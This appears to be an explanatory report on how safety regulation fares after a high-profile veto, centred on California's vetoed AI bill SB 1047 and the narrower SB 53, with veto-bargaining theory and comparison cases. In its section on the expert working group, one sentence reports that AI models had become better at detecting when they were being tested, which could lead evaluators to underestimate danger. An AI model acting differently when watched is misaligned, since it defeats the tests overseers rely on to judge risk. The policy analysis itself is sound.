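# What happens to safety regulation after a high-profile veto or failure

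## How can one tell whether a narrower law grew or kept a stronger one out?

Safety regulation is the law governments use to limit harm from products, industries and technologies. Much of it sets binding requirements, such as that a factory keep its emissions under a limit, a car pass a crash test, or a company stop selling a dangerous product. Other laws require less. They make companies publish or report what they know about a risk, and leave buyers, journalists, investors and officials to act on it. A law that mainly requires such disclosure is a transparency-first law.

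After a bill with binding requirements fails, the same government sometimes returns to the subject a year or a decade later and passes a law focused mainly on transparency. On 29 September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to put in place safeguards against catastrophic harm. Exactly one year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower law centred on disclosure (Office of the Governor of California, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). Such a law may be a first instalment that later legislators will add to, or a substitute that lets everyone stop working on the problem, and telling which is harder than it seems.

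### The sequence in four steps

First, a safety bill fails. Next, an expert commission, a temporary body that a government has asked to study the question, recommends policy. The legislature then passes a successor law on the same subject, narrower than the failed bill and mainly about disclosure. After that, the successor law grows, stays the same, shrinks, or locks in a weak standard by keeping a stronger rule out.

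In California, the commission's work was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Newsom requested it in the month of the veto, and it appeared the following June. It offered principles for future bills and took no position on any particular one.

The way a bill fails affects what can follow. A governor vetoes a bill after both chambers have passed it, usually giving reasons, and legislators can still enact it by overriding the veto. MultiState, a government-relations firm, counts 37 states that require a two-thirds vote to override, seven that require three-fifths and six that require a simple majority. Legislators don't always override a veto when they have the votes. LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto* found that 170 of the 189 bills Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed both chambers by more than two-thirds, the share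 an override needs in California. A vetoed bill therefore already has majority support, and it was blocked by one officeholder who has usually published his or her objections. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state needed safety protocols but objected to how the bill chose its targets, and a sponsor can draft a new bill that addresses objections like that.

A failed vote leaves a sponsor worse off than a veto does, because too few legislators supported the bill. In the Council of the European Union, where national ministers vote on EU laws, a large enough minority can block a draft. Reuters reported that Britain, Germany, France, Austria and the Netherlands blocked a proposed soil protection law this way. Bills also die without a vote when a legislative session ends.

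Finally, the body that proposed a law can withdraw it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew the draft soil directive in May 2014. The European Parliament's *Environment* (2014), an entry in its record of the file, gives obsolescence as the reason, but the draft had faced a blocking minority for more than seven years, according to Agence Europe's *Commission intends to withdraw draft directive on soils*. Because a withdrawn draft can't be amended, the EU had to begin again with a new proposal, the Soil Monitoring Law of 2023, which then went to the European Parliament for a first reading.

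### Floors and ceilings

Who may strengthen a law depends partly on which government passed it, because a higher government's law can override those of lower governments. This is called preemption, and it takes two forms. Suppose Congress requires every battery factory to report fires within 30 days, and one state wants reports within three. If the federal law is a floor, it sets only a minimum, so the state may require reports within three days. If it is a ceiling, the state can't set a shorter deadline, and anyone who wants one has to persuade Congress.

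American law has both floors and ceilings. Mermin's *Preemption* (2009), a guide for public health workers, cites the Clean Water Act as a floor, because states may set stricter pollution standards but not weaker ones. Federal law on pesticide labels is a ceiling, so a state could not require the word "poison" in red letters unless the federal rule required exactly the same. Mermin notes that the name "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because it also forbids states to require less. States can restrict their cities' laws in the same way. According to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2025), SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted from January 2025 on that deals specifically with how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, manage catastrophic risk.

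A statute's text does not always show whether it blocks stronger state laws. Congress can write the override into the text, or a court can infer it from the law's structure and purpose. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) describes two Supreme Court cases on car safety with opposite outcomes. In 2000 the Court held that state-law suits over missing driver's airbags were barred because federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice among types of restraint, even though the statute's own preemption clause did not cover such suits. In 2011 it let a state claim over a rear seatbelt proceed because it decided that giving carmakers a choice between two kinds of belt was not an important aim of the federal rule. A state may therefore learn that a federal minimum was also a maximum only after it has gone further and lost in court.

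### Scoring a law on four points

A narrower law has grown if a later change covers more actors, adds duties, adds outside checking or raises penalties. These four criteria are enough for the cases here, and keeping them fixed makes it harder to pick whichever amendment suits the story.

Who checks a company's disclosures matters especially in a transparency-first law, because a company that reports on itself can report selectively. Tobacco companies privately held research confirming the harm from smoking while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from that history that disclosure alone is insufficient and that someone independent has to verify it. The strongest form of verification is a third-party audit, in which an independent outside body checks the company's compliance.

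Suppose a state passes a law on battery factories after a bill to cap the number of batteries in one building fails. Five years later, the legislature amends the law.

| Point | As passed | After the amendment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Factories with over 500 workers | Factories with over 100 workers | Growth |
| What they must do | Report each fire within 30 days | Report each fire within 30 days | None |
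| Who checks | Nobody | An independent auditor, yearly | Growth |
| Penalty | Up to $50,000 per unreported fire | Up to $20,000 per unreported fire | Cut back |

The law grew on two points and shrank on one, but it would be a mistake to add these up into a single score, because the changes affect one another. Suppose one unreported fire in ten used to come to light. A factory that hid a fire then faced an expected fine of at most $5,000, a tenth of the $50,000 maximum. If the auditor finds half of the hidden fires, the expected fine is up to $10,000, half of the new $20,000 maximum. The upper limit on the expected fine therefore doubles, even though the maximum fine is lower. Weak enforcement could easily reverse this without any change to the text of the law.

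The amended law expanded a good deal as a disclosure law, but it still has no cap on batteries, so it is no closer to the defeated bill. A law can become broader without gaining a binding requirement, and someone who cared about the original bill will mostly care whether it gained one.

### Why lock-in is a causal claim

One can tell whether a law grew by comparing earlier and later versions of its text. Lock-in, where a narrower law keeps a stronger one out, is harder to establish because it requires showing that the stronger law would have passed otherwise.

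Even if the battery law had gone ten years without an amendment, it might not have kept a stronger law out. There may have been no serious fire, the sponsor may have retired, or the legislators who defeated the cap the first time may still have been in office and would have defeated it again even without the reporting law. A law can also grow and keep stronger ones out at the same time. For example, Congress could tighten its own fire-reporting law every few years while a ceiling in that law stopped every state from capping batteries.

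A claim of lock-in therefore needs a mechanism by which the narrower law could have blocked the stronger one. Preemption is the easiest to document because there is a clause or a court judgment to point to. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a federal ceiling can freeze regulation because it puts the whole decision in one institution at one time. If that institution had poor information or listened too closely to the industry, no other body can correct it, whereas a floor leaves other governments and the courts free to act. Defenders of ceilings answer that manufacturers can plan only if they know the rules, and that 50 differing state laws would make this impossible. Critics reply, as Mermin reports, that the feared patchwork often consists of one or two state laws. This reply also weakens some claims of lock-in, because a ceiling kept out very little where hardly any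 state was about to act.

A heavy burden of proof on the regulator is a less obvious way to keep a stronger law out. The narrower law may let an agency set limits only after proving that the harm is serious and that no cheaper remedy would work. The battery agency would then have authority that it could seldom use, and legislators could cite that authority as a reason not to pass anything new. How much this matters depends on what the law makes companies disclose, since good fire reports might give the agency the evidence it needs to meet the burden.

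The narrower law may also reduce political pressure for a stronger one. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. When companies adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek tough regulation, most of all when every company in the industry had joined. The experiments concerned voluntary measures, so they support the mechanism for statutes only by analogy. A law might reassure people more than a company's promise does, but it might also create an agency whose staff and data keep attention on the subject. Pressure can also fade when the law sets only a floor, because states that are free to go further may lose interest.

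Showing that a narrow law kept out a stronger one requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, as well as a mechanism. The closest available comparison is usually a similar place that defeated a similar bill and then passed nothing. If that place has a battery cap ten years later and the state with the reporting law has none, lock-in is somewhat more plausible, but if neither has one, it is much less so. It also helps to choose the right period, and Bommasani and colleagues sensibly limited their historical comparisons to moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, though historians must still imagine the other outcome. Their example of the early internet also shows how loosely people use the term "locked in". The network's security flaws became locked in through technical design, not because a narrow statute blocked a better one.

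Other evidence points the opposite way. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Flachsland and colleagues argue that early climate policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones, using Germany and California as examples. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, studied a much broader sample, the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. But this is evidence about the order in which policies were adopted, and governments that were always willing to price carbon may simply have started with the easier measures.

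### How the choice of cases biases the answer

Most cases that people cite in this debate are famous, often because of how they ended. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Scholars had noticed that a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, all repressed organised labour, and concluded that repression helped growth. Geddes scored labour repression from 1 to 4 and compared it with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among a group of East Asian countries, but 7 per cent in a broad sample of developing countries that included slow growers, where the slope was slightly negative.

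Collecting only laws that kept stronger ones out creates the same problem. Even if industry supported every one of them, it may have supported just as many laws that later grew. Collier and Mahoney (1996) argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that selection bias should worry qualitative researchers even if they have no interest in generalising beyond the cases they chose.

By MultiState's figures, governors vetoed roughly 800 bills in the 2025–2026 sessions, and historians will study hardly any of them. CalMatters found six bills in 2025 that Newsom had vetoed before and vetoed again. The cases that do get studied probably leave out mainly the uneventful outcomes. Laws that grew into major regulatory systems or ended in scandal attract attention, while a reporting law that sat unchanged for 30 years attracts none. If so, famous cases will understate how often little happens. They can still show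 that a mechanism exists and how it worked, but they can't show how likely it is.

Few of the cases in the table include all three of the first steps, which further limits their use as evidence. California's AI laws went through all three in order within a year. American cybersecurity did too, on a generous reading, but over a decade and with a commission whose subject was much wider than the defeated bill. Australia went through them in the wrong order, with the reporting law first and the defeat last. The other cases lack a clear commission or a single defeated bill, so they can help in judging one link in the sequence, such as what becomes of a narrow law once it exists, but are of little use in judging the whole.

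| Case | Defeated bill | Expert commission | Narrower law |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, California | Yes: vetoed 2024 | Yes: reported 2025 | Yes: signed 2025 |
| Cigarettes, United States | Partly: stricter state proposals, no single bill | Yes: Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | Yes: one-line warning on packs, 1966 |
| Soil, European Union | Yes: blocked in the Council, withdrawn 2014 | No: advisory groups only | Yes: monitoring law, proposed 2023 |
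| Emissions, Australia | Yes: emissions trading, voted down 2009 | Yes, but before the defeat: 2008 | Yes, but before the defeat: reporting law, 2007 |
| Fracking, United States | Yes: federal and state bills, voted down or left to expire | In some states | Yes: state laws on disclosing chemicals |
| Cybersecurity, United States | Yes: blocked in the Senate, 2012 | Yes: reported 2020 | Yes: voluntary information sharing, 2015; incident reporting, 2022 |
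| Privacy, United States | Yes: federal bills left to expire | No | Yes: state laws on breach notices and privacy policies |

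## What did California veto in 2024, and what did it enact in 2025?

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and legislators amended it many times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August. Some changes made the bill tougher. One committee proposed that outside audits start in 2028, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, but the final text had them start in 2026. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave final approval the next day. Plural Policy (2024) reports that the bill reached Newsom on 9 September and that he vetoed it on the 29th.

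Legislators did not have the votes to override the veto. Only 48 of the Assembly's 80 members had voted for the bill, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and an override takes 54. Most of the other bills Newsom vetoed that year had passed with enough votes for an override.

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and its early title mentioned only foundation models (the general-purpose systems behind chatbots), whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert commission Newsom had requested, published its final report on 17 June. On 8 July, Wiener amended SB 53 to require developers to publish and report safety information.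 A committee strengthened the bill on 16 July, and amendments on 5 September cut it back. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) shows 59 Assembly votes for it on 12 September, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows the Senate agreeing by 29 to 8 the next day. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The September votes on SB 53 are a better guide to support for AI rules than the unanimous Senate vote in May, when most of the rules were not yet in the bill. Both September votes were above two-thirds, so SB 53 had the broad majority in the Assembly that SB 1047 had lacked.

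### The two texts side by side

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both define the models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, starting at 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion). The two bills differ on almost everything else.

| Point | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, or at least 3 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune (train further) a model already that large | Over 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning |
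| Money | Computing worth over $100 million for training, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | No test for basic duties; annual revenue over $500 million for the fuller ones |
| Safety plan | Developers write it before training and must take reasonable care against critical harm | Large developers publish one, choose its content and must follow it |
| Release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers publish a report with each new model |
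| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No duty |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent auditor, from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Compute providers | Must identify customers, keep records for seven years and be able to cut off a customer's training run | No duty |
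| Oversight | New nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which approves regulations | No new body |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Protects employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |

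SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. SB 53 instead uses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Both bills exclude harm from information that people can readily find elsewhere.

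The most important difference is the duty of care. SB 1047 would have legally required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and to withhold a model if they judged the remaining risk unreasonable. In SB 53, due care appears only in the opening findings, where legislators wrote that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking it. Findings explain a law's purpose but impose no duties.

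SB 53 still contains one binding requirement beyond disclosure. A large developer must comply with its own published plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine if it does not. A company that promises to test whether each of its models could help someone make bioweapons has to run those tests. But the company writes the plan itself and can change it at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state could do little to stop a company from weakening its plan, though the public would see the change.

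The rules on incidents also differ by more than the deadline. A frontier model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. If thieves copied them, SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to tell the Attorney General, provided the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death or injury. The state may therefore learn of the most worrying thefts too late to act, though developers may report them sooner.

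The penalties are harder to rank. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million, because the bill set fines as a percentage of computing cost and covered models trained from scratch only if that cost exceeded $100 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. However, SB 53 is stricter about paperwork, because a large developer can be fined merely for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047 would have fined developers only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic reports and disclose incidents, but SB 53's clause on fines does not mention them.

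### How well the objections to SB 1047 fit its text

In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He was right about the bill's scope, which would have excluded a biology model trained for $20 million however dangerous it was. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027 on, but not the $100 million minimum.

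But SB 53 has the same weakness. It starts at the same computing threshold and reserves its fuller duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups raised this objection to both bills, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build influential models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 16 July, reprints their letter. If the focus on size had been decisive, Newsom would have had reason to veto SB 53 as well. I would not call the objection insincere, but it can't explain why one bill became law and the other did not. SB 53's lighter duties probably can.

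Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored where a model was used, so strict standards would apply to even basic tasks if a large system performed them. The bill's duties did apply whatever the model's use, but they concerned only critical harm, so an auditor would not have checked a customer-service bot's everyday replies. A developer may sell the same model to a bank, a school and a chemist, so somebody has to examine the model itself at some point. SB 53, too, applies whatever the model's use.

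Newsom's third complaint was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. SB 1047 would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also required the state's guidance to be consistent with that of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body whose evidence-based work Newsom praised in the same message. But the ban on release depended on whether a risk was unreasonable, and there was no agreed way to measure that. The bill gave courts some factors to consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those of its competitors, and left the rest to judgment. This seems to me the strongest objection, though it applies much more to the ban on release than to the audits or incident reports.

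Open models raised a different problem, because their developers publish the weights and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The final text defined a full shutdown to cover only training and the copies that the developer controls, so it did not support critics' fear that a duty to be able to shut a model down would in effect forbid publishing weights. Liability was a more serious concern, because developers also had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not pose unreasonable risks, and these included copies that strangers had modified. One clumsily drafted clause on fine-tuned copies can be read to reach only fine-tuning that cost over $10 million, which would have excluded a hobbyist's cheap modification. Companies deciding whether to publish their weights would not have known which reading a court would adopt, and some might have decided not to publish.

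Opponents also warned that the rules would slow innovation, especially at startups. Few startups spend $100 million on computing for one model, so the direct burden of SB 1047 would have fallen on large companies. The worry makes more sense for startups that depend on other firms' open models. In 2025, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made a weaker version of the argument, telling the committee that SB 53 would overload startups and relied on an arbitrary $100 million threshold for computing costs. That threshold was in SB 1047, not SB 53. The $100 million figure that the committee was adding to SB 53 referred to a company's annual revenue, which made the bill less likely to cover startups.

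Supporters of both bills believed that companies should not be the only judges of their own safety, and Newsom accepted much of that view. In his veto message, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe and that a California-only approach might be justified. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Secure AI Project and its allies argued that companies were managing severe risks without any obligation to tell the public how, and that the bill required little beyond what the companies had already promised.

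Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, backed SB 53, writing that without it laboratories might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes in order to compete. The duty to follow a published framework helps with this, but only until a company rewrites its framework. Anthropic also contrasted the bill with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", which overstates how prescriptive SB 1047 was. SB 1047 specifically required a shutdown capability, but it mostly required "reasonable" or "appropriate" measures and let developers write their own plans. Anthropic may have been thinking of the more specific guidance that the state could have added every year.

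### What the working group recommended

Newsom had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley to lead the working group. They published a draft in March 2025, took comments and finished in June.

By then the evidence that Newsom had found lacking was stronger. Bommasani and colleagues described what had changed since the veto in their final report. OpenAI had rated the risk of its models as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy. Its o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Models had also become better at detecting when someone was testing them, which could lead evaluators to underestimate the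 danger. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, and Bommasani and colleagues still called the evidence on the gravest risks inconclusive. Even so, California adopted weaker rules in September 2025, although the case for strict ones was better than it had been a year earlier.

SB 53 closely follows several of the group's recommendations. The group wanted companies to disclose how they manage risk and what their tests find before release, and the frameworks and transparency reports do this. It recommended requiring developers to report harmful events and letting users report them, and the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from both. It also wanted protection for whistleblowers who expose dangers that break no law, and SB 53 protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" arising from catastrophic risk, even if the company has done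 nothing illegal.

SB 53 left out the group's advice on outside verification. Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of a technology this new, and that independent evaluators bring scale, diversity and freedom from commercial ties. They proposed safe harbours, which would legally protect outsiders who test models. SB 53 has no safe harbour and no audit requirement. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties and summarise how far they took part in testing a new model, but it could apparently report that they took no part. The group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, which SB 53 uses for its fuller duties.

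None of the group's eight principles proposes making developers liable for harm their models cause, and its report treats disclosure and verification partly as a way for companies to reduce their exposure to lawsuits. SB 53 left out the damages that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General recover, which was consistent with the group's advice. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary law, which both bills left in place.

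One of the eight principles is that early choices in technology and policy create "path dependencies", because people build around them and changing them later becomes difficult. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that governments should therefore build in safety early. Their main evidence is the early internet, which is a loose analogy, since a legislature can amend a law quickly if it has the votes.

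If early policy choices tend to persist, that could help or harm the prospects of SB 53, because a reporting channel created early is easy to extend, but an audit requirement added late has to fit companies whose habits are already set. The drafting of SB 53 modestly supports this idea. The bill kept SB 1047's 10²⁶ threshold, CalCompute, enforcement by the Attorney General and the anonymous channel for worried employees, although the working group thought computing power was at best an easy first filter for finding risky models. SB 1047's audit requirement was dropped, however, and early choices seem to persist mainly when nobody with influence objects to them.

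### How SB 53 shrank before it passed

At the July hearing the committee tried to add verification to the bill. Its staff compared self-assessment by AI companies to students grading their own exams. Wiener agreed to yearly audits, but only from 2030, because commenters had told the working group that the field lacked standards and qualified evaluators. The committee also required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but not to have that ability. It noted that New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting the governor's decision, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it added the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It also lowered the threshold for catastrophic risk from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50.

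The amendments of 5 September removed much of this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cuts in its second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), for the 11 September hearing, and explains that they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Point | After the July hearing | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
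| Highest penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create grave danger | $1 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Theft of model weights | Developers report it | Developers report it if death or injury results |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Developers publish them | Developers send confidential summaries to the state |
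| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not covered by the new protections |

Several of these changes match what the trade groups had asked for in their July letter. They objected to giving the Attorney General power over the law's scope, to treating contractors as employees and to requiring developers to describe safety measures "in detail". The signed text gives the Attorney General no such power, and a framework need only describe how a developer "approaches" each topic. The new protections exclude contractors, including outside testers and auditors, as the committee's staff pointed out. The groups also wanted the ban on false statements to require intent, and they got an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. They didn't get everything they wanted, since the law still sorts companies by size, and they were still asking for amendments at the September hearing.

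The September text was tougher than the July one in two respects. It added the words "comply with" to the duty to implement a framework, and made failure to comply grounds for a penalty. It also dropped the sliding scale of fines. Under that scale, a harmless and unknowing violation would have cost at most $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first one. The trade groups complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The fine must depend on the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose anything near the maximum for a late report.

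The July version of SB 53 matters for judging lock-in because it was the strongest realistic alternative to the law that passed in 2025. SB 1047 was already dead, and nobody had the votes to revive it over a veto. The July version included audits, higher penalties and power for the Attorney General to widen its scope, and the committee approved it 10–0. It is impossible to know whether Newsom would have signed it. A later bill that added audits would count as growth, but it would only restore a requirement that the July 2025 version already had.

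### The clauses that invite revision

SB 53's findings acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The law also requires the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers, and which companies count as large. The department must consult academics, industry and open-source developers, and prefer definitions that a company can apply to itself before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. Each year, the Office of Emergency Services must report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on what whistleblowers have disclosed, with names and trade secrets removed. Legislators will therefore have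 a regular occasion to reconsider the law, and perhaps some evidence for changing it.

These reviews are weaker than what SB 1047 offered. Under that bill, a state agency would have reset the computing thresholds by regulation every year, with the Board of Frontier Models approving the result, and would have issued binding rules for auditors. Under SB 53, the department can only give yearly advice on who is covered. It isn't instructed to consider whether developers should do more, or whether anyone should check their work. Any change to the statute requires a new bill, which means another round of industry letters and another signature from the governor. The trade groups reasonably argued that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers. But this arrangement makes expanding the law a political effort each time, while SB 1047 would have made part of that expansion routine.

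SB 53 overrides new local rules on catastrophic risk, so cities and counties can't try the audits that the Legislature dropped. The Office of Emergency Services may let companies follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, but it must withdraw that permission if the rule stops meeting that standard. A weaker federal rule could therefore replace California's only if federal law overrode the state's.

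## How often do defeated bills return, and what do expert commissions change?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed a weaker bill by the same senator. Since the late 1970s, many political scientists have treated a veto as one move in a negotiation, which would explain what happened. In *Veto Bargaining* (2000), the best-known account, Charles Cameron studied what Congress does after a president rejects a bill.

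### Why a vetoed bill comes back weaker

In the simplest version of the theory, a legislature makes an offer and the executive can only accept or refuse it. If each side knew what the other would accept, there would be no vetoes, because legislators would weaken a doomed bill before passing it. A veto therefore requires a disagreement and some uncertainty about what the executive will accept. In Cameron's model, the legislature can try again. Legislators learn from a veto that the executive is harder to please than they had hoped, so they return with a concession.

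*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives a numerical example that works as well for a governor as for a president. Every possible policy lies on a line from 0, which is no law, to 1, which is the law the legislature wants. The governor's ideal policy is 0.6 if he or she is flexible and 0.25 if reluctant, but the legislature doesn't know which. Each player's loss is the distance between the outcome and that player's ideal.

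| Loss to | No law (0) | Half-strength bill (0.5) | Full bill (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flexible governor | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Reluctant governor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A reluctant governor vetoes the full bill but will sign the half-strength one, which is no worse for him than no law. A flexible governor would sign either but prefers the half-strength bill.

Suppose the governor is equally likely to be flexible or reluctant, and that after a veto there is a 70% chance that the legislature never returns to the subject. The legislature sends the full bill first. A flexible governor loses 0.4 by signing. If he vetoes in the hope of a weaker bill, his average loss is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45, so he signs. Only a reluctant governor vetoes, and if the bill returns, it is at half strength and he signs it. The legislature's average loss is therefore 0.5 × (0.3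 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.425, which is less than the certain loss of 0.5 from sending the weak bill at the start.

The result changes if bills return more easily. When the chance of a breakdown is only 40%, a flexible governor who vetoes loses 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average, less than the 0.4 he loses by signing. He therefore has a reason to veto a bill that he prefers to no law, and legislators can no longer be sure that a veto means reluctance. Cameron argued that important bills return more easily because powerful backers keep them on the agenda. He predicted that executives would veto such bills more often, that legislators would pass them again more often and concede less, and that a second veto would be more likely.

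SB 1047 was an important bill with a determined sponsor, so the theory predicts that it would have returned with concessions even if Newsom had never asked for expert advice. SB 53's narrow scope is therefore weak evidence that the California working group made a difference.

### What the record of presidential vetoes shows

Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reviews his data on 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed only about 2% of the bills that Congress passed, but as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. After a veto, Congress often revised major bills and sent them back but usually dropped minor ones, probably because time for debate is scarce. When Cameron compared the votes on the original and returning versions of a bill, the dividing line between supporters and opponents had commonly moved towards the president, which suggests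 that the content had moved too. Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in 1947 and 1948, and by the time Congress had the votes to override him, it had reduced the wealthiest taxpayers' cut by 15%.

Vetoed bills return less often through overrides. In Cameron's period, Congress tried to override about half of the vetoes it could challenge and succeeded in about 45% of those attempts. Overrides were much rarer over a longer period, with McCarty and Poole (1995), in *Veto Power and Legislation*, counting 104 overrides of 1,448 such vetoes between 1789 and 1992, or 7%.

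Much of the weakening happens before any veto. Guenther and Kernell's *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* follows the bills that presidents threatened to veto between 1985 and 2016, and finds that Congress dropped about half of the provisions the presidents objected to. Comparable provisions that no president had threatened survived much more often. A study that starts from the text sent to the president will therefore underestimate how much a bill has lost.

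John Gilmour doubts that most vetoes result from honest bargaining. He reasoned that if Congress passes bills because it is unsure what the president will accept, reporters should be unsure too. For *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, he read newspaper coverage of vetoed bills from six Congresses between 1987 and 2000, all facing a president of the other party. Leaving out minor bills, he found 78 vetoes. Reporters had described 30 as certain, 17 as threatened, and only 13 as uncertain. Of 86 fairly controversial bills that became law, only one had faced a veto threat when Congress passed it, so the threats were rarely bluffs. Gilmour concluded that congressional majorities often staged a veto to make the president look bad.

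President Clinton vetoed Republican welfare reform before signing a version in 1996. Cameron cites the case as an example of bargaining, while Gilmour lists it as probable blame politics because newspapers had called the first veto a foregone conclusion. Gilmour's test is good at showing when a bill's immediate fate was certain. It can't show that legislators had no interest in a later deal, because a party can pass a bill to embarrass the president and still settle for part of it afterwards.

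The dispute affects how to judge the narrower laws that follow. If the first bill was only for show, its sponsors never expected the stronger rule to become law, and a later compromise gave up little that they could have won. SB 1047 looks more like bargaining, because Newsom belonged to the same party as the bill's sponsor and had not committed to signing or vetoing it when it reached him.

Some bills return without getting any closer to becoming law. *New Directions in Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and Gibson, 2020) describes majorities that repeatedly pass nearly the same hopeless bill to prove their loyalty to activists and donors. *The Washington Post* counted 54 attempts to repeal all or part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, in the first four years after Republicans took the House. Estimates of how often bills return therefore depend on whether such attempts are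 counted separately, as a single return, or not at all.

How often defeated bills return also depends on how long one waits. In 1988, his last year in office, President Reagan vetoed limits on advertising during children's television, but Congress enacted such limits in 1990. Gilmour's count of repeated vetoes leaves this case out because it covers only bills that the same president vetoed twice. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave in 1990 and again in 1992, and Clinton signed it in 1993. Both laws imposed binding requirements, and their supporters gained more from a new president than they could have by bargaining with the old one.

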